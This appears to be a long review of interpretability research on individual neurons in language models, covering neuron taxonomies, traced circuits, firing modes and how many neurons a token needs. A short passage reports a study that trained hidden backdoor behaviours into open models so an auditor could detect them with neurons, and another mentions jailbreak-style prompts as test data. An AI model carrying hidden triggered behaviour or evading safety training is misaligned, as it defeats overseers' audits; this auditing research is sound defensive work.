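Different types of neuron are common at different depths, which suggests that a model may work in stages. Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, looked for such stages by deleting single layers or swapping neighbouring ones in GPT-2 and Pythia models. The models generally kept 72–95% of their original prediction accuracy, but deleting the first layer ruined their predictions. The researchers proposed four stages based on these and other experiments.

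| Stage | What happens | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Detokenization | The model combines nearby tokens into words and names | Deleting or swapping the first layer is disastrous |
| Feature engineering | It builds up information about the context | Simple classifiers can read more from the residual stream, but the next-token prediction hardly improves |
| Prediction ensembling | It turns this information into candidate next tokens | Prediction neurons appear |
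| Residual sharpening | It removes information it no longer needs and adjusts its confidence | Suppression neurons outnumber prediction neurons |

Neuron types provide evidence only for the last two stages. Prediction neurons were most common about 85% of the way through the models, and suppression neurons were most common in the final layers. Their numbers varied widely between model families. In Microsoft's Phi models, nearly 15% of the neurons per layer were prediction neurons, five to eight times the proportion in GPT-2.

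Lad and colleagues also used classifiers to test how well neurons indicated that the next token would be "ing". Classifiers that used several prediction or suppression neurons did better than any that used only one, so labels for individual neurons would miss what they contribute together. The researchers cautioned that the boundaries between stages are fuzzy and that several stages can happen at once. They also noted that their results are averages over many tokens, and a model may process a person's name quite differently from a comma.

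### Taxonomies of current models

Most current language models have gated neurons, and the older types cover very few of them. In *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, Gerstner and Schütze searched OLMo-7B for prediction, suppression, partition and entropy neurons, and for neurons that switch attention heads off. Of the model's 352,256 neurons, 349,521 fitted none of these types. Their own weight-based classes include every neuron, but 55% of OLMo-7B's neurons fall into the class for neurons that write in a direction they do not read, which is defined mostly by what its members lack.

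More recent schemes often sort neurons by the kind of data they handle. Yin, Gu and Shen (2025), in *Neuron-Guided Interpretation of Code LLMs*, looked for neurons specific to C++, Java, Python, Go or JavaScript. For each language, they gave a neuron the score

score = average of |activation| × |effect of a small change in activation on the prediction error|

A neuron counted as specific to a language if its score for that language was at least 1.5 times its score for any other. A hypothetical neuron scoring 0.6 for Python and 0.3 for JavaScript would pass, but it would fail if its JavaScript score were 0.45. The researchers then ranked the neurons that passed and kept the top 1%.

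In Llama-3.1-8B, neurons specific to one language made up less than 0.7% of the total, and another 0.9% were important for all five languages. These figures depend partly on the cutoff, because a looser one than the top 1% would have kept more neurons. They also include units in attention blocks, so they are not shares of MLP neurons alone.

Yin and colleagues checked the labels by setting each group of neurons to zero and asking the model to write programs. Removing the 315 Go neurons cut the share of Go problems that Llama solved within three attempts from 34.8% to 4.3%, while its Python score hardly changed. The label "Python-specific" was less accurate in Llama, because removing those neurons cut the Python score from 46.3% to 7.9% but also cut the JavaScript score from 40.9% to 9.2%. In Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, removing the Python neurons barely affected JavaScript, so the same label can mean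 different things in different models.

An older method, LAPE, classifies neurons only by how unevenly they fire across languages. When Yin and colleagues removed the neurons LAPE had labelled Python-specific, Llama's Python score fell only to 42.8%. A neuron may fire mainly on Python because Python code contains a particular word, yet be of little use for writing Python.

*Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) compares LAPE with a newer method for finding neurons specific to human languages. In the first layer, LAPE selected 43 neurons and the new method 22, with one in common. Over the first ten layers, LAPE selected 275 and the new method 164, with 49 in common. Both methods still found that these neurons were concentrated in the early and late layers.

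Models that process both images and text have their own taxonomies. *NeuPAT* (2026) sorts neurons by role to decide which ones to adjust when a language model learns to handle images. About 45% are "shared" neurons that respond strongly to both kinds of input, 20% are associated with language, 20% are suited to adapting to images, and 15% are "reserve" neurons that respond weakly to everything. This leaves no neuron unclassified, but the "shared" label gives little information about what a neuron does, and the group could easily include polysemantic neurons.

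### Types based on function

Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, grouped neurons instead of sorting them individually. For each of 10 million prompts, they estimated which five neurons in each layer of Llama-3.1-8B had the most influence on the predicted next token. They linked neurons that appeared on these lists together unusually often, then used an algorithm to divide the linked neurons into groups. They tested the groups on new prompts by setting neurons to zero.

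A language model then examined what changed when each group was missing and assigned the group to one of eight classes.

| What the group does | Share of explained prompts it helps explain | Share of groups |
|---|---|---|
| Completes common phrases | 31.3% | 42.3% |
| Suppresses particular tokens | 19.6% | 19.5% |
| Handles formatting | 19.4% | 9.3% |
| Handles grammar | 15.3% | 2.9% |
| Completes parts of words | 6.0% | 8.0% |
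| Promotes words on a topic | 3.0% | 9.0% |
| Retrieves or computes something | 2.9% | 3.7% |
| Other | 2.5% | 5.3% |

The "other" class is small, but the table includes only groups that passed the tests on at least ten prompts. On 10.3% of new prompts, at least one of the researchers' groups of up to 128 neurons explained the contribution of one or more layers, compared with 3% for a random baseline. Most of what the model does therefore falls outside the scheme. Shilov and colleagues also warn that some labels may be inaccurate or too broad.

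Sorting neurons one layer at a time can hide the fact that neurons in different layers work together. A group of 17 neurons that helps the model close HTML tags is spread over 13 layers, from the first to the 29th, and sorting each layer separately could give these neurons several different labels.

### Why so many neurons have no type

Put side by side, the schemes leave very different shares of neurons unsorted.

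| Scheme | Network | Neurons with a type | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edge and colour families | InceptionV1, first layer | 85% | 15% |
| Universal neurons | GPT-2 Medium | 1.3% | 98.7% |
| Roles based on output | OLMo-7B | 0.8% | 99.2% |
| Specific to one programming language, or important for all | Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 98.4% |
| Weight-based classes | OLMo-7B | 100% | None, but 55% are in a catch-all class |

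The last column shows the share of neurons without a type, which isn't the same as the share that are polysemantic. A neuron may have no type because it responds to several unrelated things, because it narrowly missed a threshold, or because nobody wrote a test for what it does. A neuron that fires only for chess openings would have no type in the scheme for programming languages, however easy it was to understand. So 99% of neurons can have no type in one scheme even if 90% of neuron poles have one main job, as Cammarata estimates for Qwen3-32B.

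The types in a taxonomy can overlap, differ between studies and leave some neurons out. Most schemes in the table fall far short of covering every neuron, and the ones that do cover every neuron put whatever remains in a broad class.

Types also overlap. A token detector in OPT that fires on "title" and makes the model less likely to predict that word has one type based on its input and another based on its output. In OLMo-7B, 21 neurons passed the test for switching off attention heads, but 17 of them already had another role. Gerstner and Schütze avoided further overlaps by fixing the number of partition neurons at 1,000 in advance, then setting the threshold for prediction and suppression neurons high enough that no neuron belonged to both groups. These cutoffs also left more neurons unclassified.

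Neuron types are not always stable across text samples or models. A neuron that looks dead may just have a rare trigger. If it fires once in every 100 million tokens on average, there is about an 82% chance that it will never fire in a sample of 20 million. Voita and colleagues acknowledge this possibility. They also found no dead neurons in the OPT model with 350 million parameters, which applies normalisation after each attention and MLP block, while the other OPT models apply it before.

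Types can also change during training. In a small model trained by Voita and colleagues, positional neurons that switched on and off repeatedly along the text were present after 300,000 training steps but not after 150,000. Universal neurons are more durable. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) followed five models through training and found that over 80% of these neurons were still universal at later stages. But few neurons are universal, so this is little evidence about the stability of the rest.

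Results from older models may not hold for gated ones. Neurons that weaken the direction they detect are mostly in the earlier layers of GPT-2, but mostly in the later layers of the 12 gated models that Gerstner and Schütze studied.

### A thousand neurons and three tests

An invented example shows how overlaps and thresholds affect the totals. Suppose a layer has 1,000 neurons. Researchers test each one to see whether it detects a particular token, whether it depends on position and whether it promotes a related set of next tokens. At a medium threshold, 300 neurons pass the token test, 200 the position test and 250 the output test. Sixty pass both the token and position tests, 90 the token and output tests, and 40 the position and output tests. These figures include 20 neurons that pass all three. The number that pass at least one test is

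300 + 200 + 250 − 60 − 90 − 40 + 20 = 580

This leaves 420 neurons without a type. If a report listed 30% token neurons, 20% position neurons, 25% output neurons and 42% unsorted, the percentages would add up to 117%.

To make the total 100%, the researchers could give each neuron only the label for the first test it passes, but the shares would then depend on the order of the tests. Running the token test first would give 300 token neurons (30%), while running it last would give only 170 (17%), because the other 130 would already have a label.

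Moving the thresholds changes the leftovers as well.

| Threshold | Token | Position | Output | More than one type | No type |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 150 | 100 | 120 | 50 | 685 |
| Medium | 300 | 200 | 250 | 150 | 420 |
| Loose | 450 | 350 | 400 | 350 | 220 |

A looser threshold leaves fewer neurons unsorted but assigns more neurons to several types, and a stricter one does the opposite. None of the three settings puts every neuron in exactly one type, and a published figure for "unsorted neurons" is hard to interpret without knowing the thresholds used.

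### Ways to improve a taxonomy

The simplest improvement is to allow several labels per neuron. In the invented layer, 430 neurons would have one label, 130 would have two and 20 would have three. The order of the tests would no longer affect the results, and combinations of labels can be informative. In OLMo-7B, about half of the depletion neurons also have a role based on their output, compared with 0.2% of conditional enrichment neurons. But two labels might describe one function, such as "detects 'title'" and "suppresses 'title'", or two, such as "detects 'title'" and "detects 'volcano'". To tell which, researchers would have to check whether both labels apply to the same firings.

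Labelling each pole of a gated neuron separately removes one common cause of overlap. A neuron that promotes place names when positive and verbs when negative gets one clear label at each pole. Some types hardly make sense without this step, because output weights alone can't show whether a gated neuron promotes a set of tokens or suppresses it. Gerstner and Schütze had to guess the usual sign from the similarity between the gate and up weights, and did not consider this guess very trustworthy. But labelling poles doubles the number of units, and some of the new ones may hardly matter, such as the weak positive pole of the "John" neuron.

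Types based on function can help when a neuron's triggers have no obvious topic in common. Although the "John" neuron is hard to classify by subject, it fits easily among neurons that promote a particular name. Olah and colleagues met the same problem in InceptionV1, where an automatic method matched one neuron most closely with cats, though the neuron seemed to detect whiskers pointing left. However, a neuron's function is harder to establish than its topic, because this usually requires ablation and a neuron may take part in several functions. Shilov and colleagues' algorithm puts each neuron in only one group at a time, which they acknowledge can separate neurons that work together. They ran it at six levels of detail, partly because no single level suited every function. Groups from the best single level explained part of the prediction on 5.7% of prompts, and groups from all six levels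 combined did so on 10.3%.

*Deciphering Functions of Neurons in Vision-Language Models* (2025) gives each neuron a set of probabilities rather than a single label. It uses the examples that activate a neuron most strongly to estimate how likely the neuron is to be visual, text, multimodal or unknown. With a cutoff of 80%, only about 31% of neurons have a clear type, including the 5.7% that are clearly "unknown". In the paper's example, a neuron has probabilities of 0.4 for visual, 0.1 for text, 0.3 for multimodal and 0.2 for unknown. Assigning every neuron its most likely type would leave none unsorted, but this one would count as visual despite a 0.6 probability of being something else.

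Keeping the probabilities avoids that mistake, and the totals always add up to 100%. But an intermediate probability is ambiguous. A neuron rated half visual and half text might respond to dogs in both pictures and words, or to photographs of dogs and unrelated passages about tax.

Giving a neuron several labels, or one for each pole, is easy and corrects errors that come only from how people count. Graded membership makes uncertain cases visible but does not explain them. Only types based on function address what a puzzling neuron contributes, and so far they cover a small part of what a model does.

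### Do early layers handle words and middle layers concepts?

Counts of neuron types are weak evidence for a common summary of this research, that early layers handle pieces of words and middle layers handle concepts, partly because some types are much easier to detect than others. Suppose a layer contains 200 token neurons and 200 concept neurons, and tests find 80% of the token neurons but only 10% of the concept neurons. Researchers will count 160 token neurons and 20 concept neurons, and the layer will seem to handle mostly tokens.

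Comparing the same type across layers is safer. If the same test finds 160 token neurons in an early layer and 10 in a later one, token neurons probably become rarer. But these counts don't show what replaces them, or that early layers consist mostly of token detectors, which were a tiny fraction of all neurons even in the largest OPT model.

Experiments that measure whole layers, without sorting neurons, provide better evidence. Yin and colleagues compared a model's internal vectors for programs that did the same thing in different programming languages. In Llama-3.1-8B, the vectors were most alike in layers 8 to 15. The researchers also trained simple classifiers to read the grammatical role of each piece of code, and these did worst at layer 9, near the start of that range. Both results suggest that the middle layers represent what a program does more clearly than how it was written. The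 deletion experiments by Lad and colleagues, which also don't depend on sorting neurons, show that the first layer has a special role.

The two methods for finding language-specific neurons mostly selected different neurons, but both found more of them near the beginning and end of the model. This agreement makes it more plausible that those layers deal with particular languages, though it gives little reason to trust the label on any one neuron.

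Shilov and colleagues found that neurons for completing words were most common in the first layer, as expected, but had a second peak around layers 15 to 17. Neurons for grammar were concentrated from layer 18 onwards, although some people might expect a model to process grammar before meaning. This may be because the model has to use grammar again when it produces the next word.

A well-supported claim about a layer may not describe most of its neurons, because a few neurons can have a large effect. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* reports that universal neurons in the first layer influence the output disproportionately. To test which neurons a layer's function depends on, researchers could remove its sorted neurons in one experiment and its unsorted neurons in another. Suppose removing the token detectors from an early layer destroyed the model's ability to recognise words, and removing everything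 else did not. Then "this layer handles words" would be a fair summary despite the neurons without a type. If the unsorted neurons were just as necessary, the summary would describe only the part of the layer that researchers already knew how to label.

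## What a neuron does inside circuits

Researchers can also study neurons without sorting them into types. They pick one thing a model does, such as choosing between "is" and "are", and look for the neurons that produce it. These neurons and the connections between them form a circuit. To describe a neuron's role in a circuit, researchers trace what makes it fire, which earlier neurons drive it, and which later neurons use its output.

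Most researchers who traced circuits in detail built them from learned features, because they expected circuits made of neurons to be too large. Transluce disputed that expectation in November 2025 with evidence that neuron circuits can be both small and accurate. Arora and colleagues presented the work at a conference in 2026.

### The neurons behind a verb

Their main test was subject–verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. Each example paired two unfinished sentences, such as "The parents" and "The parent". The researchers measured how much higher the model scored the correct verb form than the wrong one. Some sentences included a distracting noun, such as "cars" in "The secretaries near the cars". For each of four sentence patterns, they used 300 pairs to choose the neurons and 40 new pairs to test them.

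They judged a circuit by two measures, both based on replacing activations with their averages:

faithfulness = (result with only the circuit − result with nothing) / (full result − result with nothing)

completeness = (result without the circuit − result with nothing) / (full result − result with nothing)

"With nothing" means that every unit is set to its average activation. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and, despite the name, a completeness of 0, because the model should lose the ability without the circuit. Suppose the correct verb leads by 4 points in the full model and by 0.5 with nothing. If the circuit alone gives a lead of 3.9, its faithfulness is 3.4/3.5, or 0.97. If the rest of the model gives a lead of 0.6, the circuit's completeness is 0.1/3.5, or 0.03.

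Ablating neurons one at a time would take too long, so Arora and colleagues estimated each neuron's importance:

score = (activation on this sentence − activation on its partner) × effect of a small change in activation

The effect of a small change does not always predict the effect of a large one, because the model contains curved functions such as SiLU. An older method, integrated gradients, addresses this by averaging the effect of a small change at several points between the two sentences. Arora and colleagues got better results with RelP, which holds part of each curved function at its value for the current sentence. For example, SiLU(z) equals z × σ(z), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), and RelP treats σ(z) as a constant.

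RelP also halves the credit at every multiplication. If a gated neuron has a gate reading of 2 and an up reading of 3, its activation is about 5.3. Removing either reading would remove the whole activation, so without the halving each would get credit for 5.3, and the total would be twice the activation. With the halving, each gets about 2.64.

About 200 neurons were enough for almost perfect faithfulness and completeness. With integrated gradients, neuron circuits had been somewhat larger than circuits made of sparse-autoencoder features, but with RelP the two were about the same size. Neurons also did well when the researchers chose them without using the partner sentences, which matters because most behaviour can't be neatly captured in paired sentences.

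In reaching the figure of 200, Arora and colleagues count one neuron at two positions in a sentence as two units. The task is also narrow, since the circuit only has to favour one of two verb forms. The other neurons stay at their average activations, which can still signal that a verb should come next. So the circuit explains how the model chooses between "is" and "are", but not how it determines that the sentence needs one of them.

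Arora and colleagues also score the connections between neurons in a circuit. A connection's score is the share of the later neuron's activation that comes from the earlier one, multiplied by the later neuron's importance. For example, if the later neuron's activation is 4, the earlier neuron supplies 1 of that, and the later neuron adds 2 points to the verb's lead, the connection scores 1/4 × 2 = 0.5. A person could read 200 neuron descriptions in an afternoon, but could not read the roughly 100,000 connections that the researchers needed to reach a faithfulness of over 80%, starting from the 1,000 most important neurons.

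### From Dallas to Austin

The same study traced how Llama 3.1 8B Instruct answers questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" The model has to get from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. For this question, 257 neurons each accounted for at least 0.5% of the combined score of the five most likely next tokens. Arora and colleagues picked 23 with especially meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups.

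| Group | Neurons | Some of the descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| Dallas | 2 | Mainly Houston; various places in Texas |
| Texas | 2 | Texas |
| State | 6 | "State" in English; "state" in several languages; statehood |
| Capital | 6 | "Capital" in English; Washington, D.C. |
| Say a capital | 4 | Phrases that include the word "capital" |
| Say Austin | 3 | One fires on words ending in "un" |

A neuron that usually responds to words ending in "un" can also help a model name the capital of Texas. Researchers can discover this role by examining the neuron's connections, but would be unlikely to guess it from the words that usually activate the neuron. However, this approach also gives them more freedom to interpret, because once a neuron is in the circuit, they may be tempted to find a reason for it to be there.

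Arora and colleagues tested the groups by multiplying each group's activations by a factor between −4 and 4 and checking whether the model's answer changed. It changed for every group except "state". When they suppressed the "Texas" neurons, for example, the model still named a state capital, but of another state. This is good evidence that the model represents Texas as a separate step, but weaker evidence for the exact groups, because the researchers chose a suitable factor for each one and the "state" group failed the test.

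They then changed a single "say a capital" neuron on all 50 questions in their dataset, setting it to between zero and twice its normal activation. In most cases they could switch the model's answer from the capital to the state, for example from "Austin" to "Texas". Huang and colleagues had found no task in GPT-2 XL in which swapping one neuron was enough, so single neurons can matter more than that result suggested.

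### Grouping a neuron's firings into modes

Arora and colleagues start from an answer and work back to the neurons, while Tigges and colleagues at Goodfire start from a neuron and trace what happens each time it fires strongly. The Goodfire team studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a model with gated neurons.

For each firing of a neuron, some researchers identify the earlier neurons that cause it and the later neurons that respond. They call this pattern a subcircuit and group similar subcircuits into modes. In one of their examples, a neuron that usually fires for Colorado has a rare mode for tornadoes. These invented firings show how tracing could separate the two modes.

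| Text | Earlier neurons | Later neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Ski report from Aspen | Rocky Mountains, skiing | US states, place names |
| Court case in Denver | Denver, law | US states, place names |
| Storm warning in Kansas | Wind, storms | Weather damage, shelter |

The neuron's firings on the skiing and law texts belong to one mode because later neurons use both as evidence for Colorado, even though the texts have little in common. Its firing on the storm warning has different causes and effects, so it belongs to another mode. "Colorado" and "tornado" end in the same three letters, which may be why they share a neuron.

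The number of modes depends on how similar two subcircuits have to be to count as the same mode, and on whether causes or effects count for more. The "John" neuron's firings, for example, presumably have different causes but promote the same name, so a researcher would find two modes if they gave more weight to causes and one if they gave more weight to effects.

Tigges and colleagues found that most neurons have either a single mode or one mode that accounts for nearly all of their causal effect. The rest had a few identifiable modes. A mode's share of the effect can differ from its share of the firings. If a neuron fires 900 times in one mode, changing the output by 0.05 each time, and 100 times in another, changing it by 0.01 each time, the second mode accounts for 10% of the firings but only about 2% of the effect.

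A neuron can be polysemantic without causing much trouble because later neurons also take input from other neurons. For example, if a neuron responds to both tornadoes and Colorado, and storm neurons are active too, a later neuron can use the combination as evidence for a tornado rather than Colorado. Tigges and colleagues traced two circuits to study how the model distinguishes a neuron's different meanings.

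They claim that a neuron's important firings serve a small set of functions, which a short description can cover. They don't argue that every neuron has a single meaning, and they describe some as "genuinely polysemantic". Cammarata's estimate that about 90% of neuron poles have one main function is a different measurement, made on a different model.

### Random directions as a comparison

Finding that a neuron has few modes is meaningful only if a comparison would have more. The clustering method might produce a few tidy groups from anything, much as Gemini gave labels to groups of random sentences. Tigges and colleagues therefore include random-direction baselines, which replace the single neuron with an arbitrary mixture of neurons.

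The two should differ because a random direction mixes many neurons. Suppose it combines 100 neurons in fixed proportions. Its value is high on one text because a Colorado neuron fires strongly, and on another because a neuron for French verbs does. Different earlier neurons drive these two neurons, and different later neurons use their outputs, so the direction should have many modes.

Random directions are a weak baseline, though, because a neuron can be much easier to explain than a random direction and still harder than a well-chosen one.

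### Descriptions that predict and restore firings

In the Goodfire study, language models acting as research agents ran experiments on neurons and then described what each one does. Tigges and colleagues tested these descriptions in several ways.

In the detection test, a judge model reads a description and a passage and predicts whether the neuron will fire. It was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text. Random text is an easy comparison, because a description as loose as "American places" would separate most Colorado passages from recipes and football reports. Passages about Utah would be a harder test. The judge could also be unreliable for searching a large collection. If a neuron fires in one passage in 1,000 and the judge is right 95% of the time whether or not the neuron fires, then among 100,000 passages the judge will find 95 of the 100 real cases and wrongly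 flag 4,995 others.

The simulation test is stricter because, like the ablation score that Bills and colleagues proposed, it measures an effect on the model. Tigges and colleagues ablate a neuron, which damages the model's predictions, then replace its activations with values that a judge has predicted token by token from the description. They report the result as a share of the damage that could be restored:

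share recovered = (loss when ablated − loss with simulated activations) / (loss when ablated − lowest loss that could be restored)

Suppose ablation raises the loss from 2.000 to 2.100, and the best possible replacement would lower it to 2.020. If the simulated activations lower it to about 2.042, they recover 0.058 of a possible 0.080, or 73%, the study's figure. That would be 58% of the full 0.100 increase in this example. The study's result applies to strong activations, and the remaining 27% could include real distinctions that a short description misses.

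This result is more informative than the scores in earlier studies, because a simulator can get a high correlation by predicting firings that hardly affect the model. As in other ablation tests, though, the remaining neurons may make up for the missing one, leaving little damage to repair.

The agents could also use descriptions to write texts that made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens. This shows that the descriptions identify real triggers, because a researcher who had only memorised the strongest examples would have trouble beating them. But this test can't reveal a trigger that the description leaves out. Someone who knew only about the Colorado mode could beat the corpus maximum with a paragraph about Denver, Boulder and Aspen without discovering that the neuron also fires on tornadoes. Mode classification, another of the study's tests, comes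 closer to detecting such omissions because the judge has to distinguish between firings of the same neuron.

### How many neurons does a token need?

These results all concern strong activations, so they matter most if weak activations do little. To test whether weak activations matter, Tigges and colleagues ablated the weakest 92.2% of expert-neuron activations on every token, and the model's loss rose by 2.9%. For a model with a loss of 2 nats, that is a rise of 0.058 nats, which lowers the probability of the correct next token by about 6% on average.

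Qwen3.6-35B-A3B is a mixture-of-experts model, whose MLP layers are divided into groups of neurons called experts. A component called a router selects a few experts for each token. In each layer, the selected experts contain 4,096 neurons. Tigges and colleagues kept the 320 with the strongest activations and did not alter a shared expert that processes every token.

inneratom-ai points out that once we count the shared expert, the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons under this rule, and not 7.8%. The two percentages together imply a shared expert of about 500 neurons per layer, since (320 + 500) / (4,096 + 500) is 0.18. When inneratom-ai ranked all the active neurons together, the model needed 12% of them to stay within the same 2.9% rise in loss. The original rule was therefore wasteful, because it kept every neuron in the shared expert however weakly it fired. Goodfire's finding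 survives, but a fair figure is closer to one neuron in eight than one in thirteen.

inneratom-ai then applied the 2.9% limit to 23 open models, 17 of them dense, meaning that they use all their neurons on every token. In all four dense families, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. But the models grew much faster than the share fell, so the number of neurons per token went up.

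| Family | Smallest and largest model | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million and 27 billion parameters | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 billion and 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 billion and 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 billion and 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

Part of the increase may come from the way the limit works. It allows the loss to rise by 2.9%, which is a stricter standard for larger models because they usually have a lower loss. A model with a loss of 3 nats could get worse by 0.087 nats, but one with a loss of 2 could get worse by only 0.058. This could hardly explain a twentyfold increase, though it might matter for Granite.

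These numbers aren't directly comparable with the 200 neurons that Arora and colleagues needed, because the experiments measure different things and use different methods. The 200 neurons preserve one choice between two verb forms, while the 286,000 preserve the model's predictions on ordinary text, including spelling, facts and style. inneratom-ai kept the neurons with the strongest activations, many of which may be irrelevant to the next token, and set the rest to zero. Arora and colleagues chose neurons by their estimated effect and set the rest to their average activations. So a model can use a small circuit for each behaviour and still need hundreds of thousands of neurons per token.

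inneratom-ai also found a reason to be cautious about mixture-of-experts models. Their expert neurons look unusually selective, meaning that their strongest activations fall on only a few different tokens, but this was true only on tokens that the router had sent them. If a router sends mostly numbers to one expert, every neuron in it will seem to specialise in numbers.

To find out how much the router contributed, inneratom-ai grouped the same tokens with k-means, a standard clustering algorithm, instead of the router. In two models, the neurons looked almost as selective as before, so much of their apparent selectivity came from the sorting. inneratom-ai has not run this check on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, where the choice of expert depends much less on what the token is, so the problem may be smaller there. Sorting can make neurons look more selective, but it wouldn't explain why descriptions can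 repair the damage from ablating one.

### What weak activations may carry

Thousands of weak activations could be important together even if none matters alone. Tigges and colleagues removed them all at once and found that their combined effect on typical text was small.

A small average rise in loss can still include serious damage to a few tokens. A rise of 0.058 nats per token could be spread evenly, or it could come entirely from one token in 100 whose loss rises by 5.8 nats. In the second case, the probability of the correct token would fall by a factor of about 330 in those places and stay the same everywhere else. If the affected tokens were the results of calculations or the names of rare drugs, the weak activations would matter a great deal. Researchers could check by reporting how the loss increase is distributed across tokens.

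Double-negative activations may be an example. They occur when a gated neuron's gate and up readings are both negative, and they are small because SiLU dips only slightly below zero. With an up reading of −3, a double-negative activation can't exceed 0.84, while gate and up readings of 3 produce 8.6. A rule that keeps only the strongest activations will therefore drop most double negatives. Tigges and colleagues used these activations to restore reasoning in the pruned model, so at least some small activations are useful, as they seem to be in the "again" neuron.

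Activation strength is also an imperfect measure of a neuron's contribution, because output vectors differ in length. A neuron that fires at 1 with an output vector of length 5 changes the residual stream more than one that fires at 3 with a vector of length 1. Entropy neurons have unusually long output vectors, so ranking by activation could underrate them. Ranking by activation multiplied by vector length would account for this difference and need no extra runs of the model.

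For interpretability, it matters which weak activations the model uses. Tigges and colleagues report that the model depends more on stronger firings, and that descriptions of these are more precise. Their method therefore suits behaviours that depend on strong firings, but if a behaviour depends on weak ones, the method would give its least precise descriptions for the firings that matter.

### Does it hold on unusual text?

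The results also depend on which texts the researchers used. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) praises the Goodfire work but argues that the choice of prompts and documents is of "paramount importance". Researchers began studying networks' internal computations partly to anticipate harmful behaviour that nobody had seen yet, and a method that works on familiar text may fail in those cases.

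testingthewaters would like to see tests on several kinds of text. One is a made-up pattern that the model has to learn from the prompt itself, such as a list of observations from a randomly generated process. Others include gibberish, rare tokens that make models behave strangely, the instructions that developers write for their models, and prompts designed to get around safety training.

Gibberish might activate neurons in combinations that never occur in ordinary text, so their modes would not match the ones researchers had found. A made-up pattern gives neurons for known subjects little to detect, so the model would have to rely on more general operations such as copying and comparing. A trigger phrase might activate a mode so rare that a corpus contains hardly any examples. If a mode occurs once in a billion tokens, a corpus of 10 billion will have about ten examples, and researchers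 could easily miss them unless they are among the neuron's strongest firings.

testingthewaters also proposes a simple standard, which is whether an explanation helps us predict the model's behaviour better than reading the prompt would. Noticing that a Texas neuron fires in a question about Dallas fails this standard. Predicting that the model will answer "Texas" if we change a particular "say a capital" neuron passes it.

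Shone and Dunlap compared the neurons of open models before and after researchers trained hidden behaviours into the models. Some of these behaviours were backdoors, which appear only when the prompt contains a trigger. Neurons helped an auditor find the hidden behaviours. The extra training tended to reuse functions that neurons already had, so descriptions of the original neurons should remain useful afterwards.

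They also selected neurons to detect harmful text, without training anything. These neurons generally did better than keyword or similarity searches but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. For steering a model's behaviour, neurons worked about as well as trained methods. These tests measure usefulness, and a neuron can be a good detector even if nobody understands the circuit around it. The results do show that neuron descriptions apply beyond encyclopedia text, but gibberish and newly invented patterns were not tested.

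The dataset can also affect which circuits researchers find. Shilov and colleagues looked for groups of neurons that work together in Llama-3.1-8B and found that their method was sensitive to the texts they gave it. They used educational web pages, Wikipedia and mathematics, plus 500,000 prompts aimed at behaviours that small groups of neurons were already known to support. The method could miss the circuit for a behaviour that is rare in this mixture, even if that circuit is as clear as the ones it finds.

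### From readable neurons to an explanation

Even if every neuron had a good description, we might still not understand how the model produces an answer. Small circuits are the most promising cases. Shilov and colleagues found six neurons, spread over six layers, that make Llama choose a word beginning with a vowel after "an". They measured changes in the model's predictions with KL divergence, which is zero when the predictions stay the same. On 8,000 prompts ending in "an", removing the six neurons gave a median divergence of 4.99. The median was 0.053 when they kept those six and four others that are nearly always active, and removed the rest of the 86,016 neurons in those layers.

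The six neurons seem to produce their effect together, with some contributing more than others. The table shows the average divergence on 100 prompts when the researchers kept different combinations of the six.

| Neurons kept | Divergence |
|---|---|
| All six | 0.06 |
| Any five | 0.06–0.07 |
| All except the strongest and one particular partner | 0.65 |
| Only the strongest | 0.68 |
| None | 4.56 |

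The strongest of the six neurons can produce most of the group's effect alone, yet removing it changes little if the other five remain. A researcher who ablated the neurons one at a time would conclude that none of the six was needed. Other groups are less redundant: in one that copies names from earlier in the text, removing a single neuron raised the divergence from 0.05 to 7.37. Single ablations therefore do not reliably show whether a neuron belongs in an explanation.

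This circuit also explains only part of a prediction, since it accounts for the vowel but not for why the model gives "essential" a higher probability than "important". Shilov and colleagues found a group of up to 128 neurons that explained the contribution of at least four of Llama-3.1-8B's 32 layers on 8.7% of new prompts, and of at least 12 on 3.3%. Their method examines only the last position in the prompt, so it would miss neurons that process the numbers in "2+5=" before the model reaches the equals sign. They warn that failing to find a group doesn't prove there isn't one.

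The Dallas circuit has a similar gap. The 23 neurons with meaningful descriptions provide a convincing explanation, but they are 9% of the 257 the tracing method found. Some of the other 234 may only make the answer a grammatical reply. Others may contribute to the answer in ways the explanation leaves out. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that a reasonably full circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily, and suggest better methods for grouping and describing them.

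Interference weights are a further problem. Turner, Wu and Batson point out in the Transformer Circuits Thread that two units can have a large weight between them even if they are never active together. Tracing a circuit on a particular text avoids many of these false connections, because an inactive neuron contributes nothing. But the resulting circuit explains only what the model does on that text. To explain a behaviour in general, researchers have to show that the same circuit appears across many texts, as Shilov and colleagues did for "an".

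To test the descriptions together, researchers could replace the activations of all 257 neurons in the Dallas circuit at once with activations simulated from the descriptions, then check whether the model still answers "Austin". Errors might cancel out, because redundant neurons can compensate for one another, or build up, because a small error in an early neuron changes the input to every later one. If the model still gave the right answer, and gave the predicted wrong answer when researchers changed the description of the "Texas" neurons to "California", the descriptions would explain how the model gets from Dallas to Austin.

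## Learned features and redesigned networks as alternatives to neurons

From 2023, researchers who found neurons too hard to read usually turned to sparse autoencoders. Cammarata objects that this means training a second model and studying it instead of the original, and Tigges and colleagues also prefer to study the network directly. The objection is weaker if learned features are much cleaner than neurons, or more useful. Other researchers have split up the original network's weights, or have trained new networks whose parts are easier to read.

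### How a sparse autoencoder splits a mixed neuron

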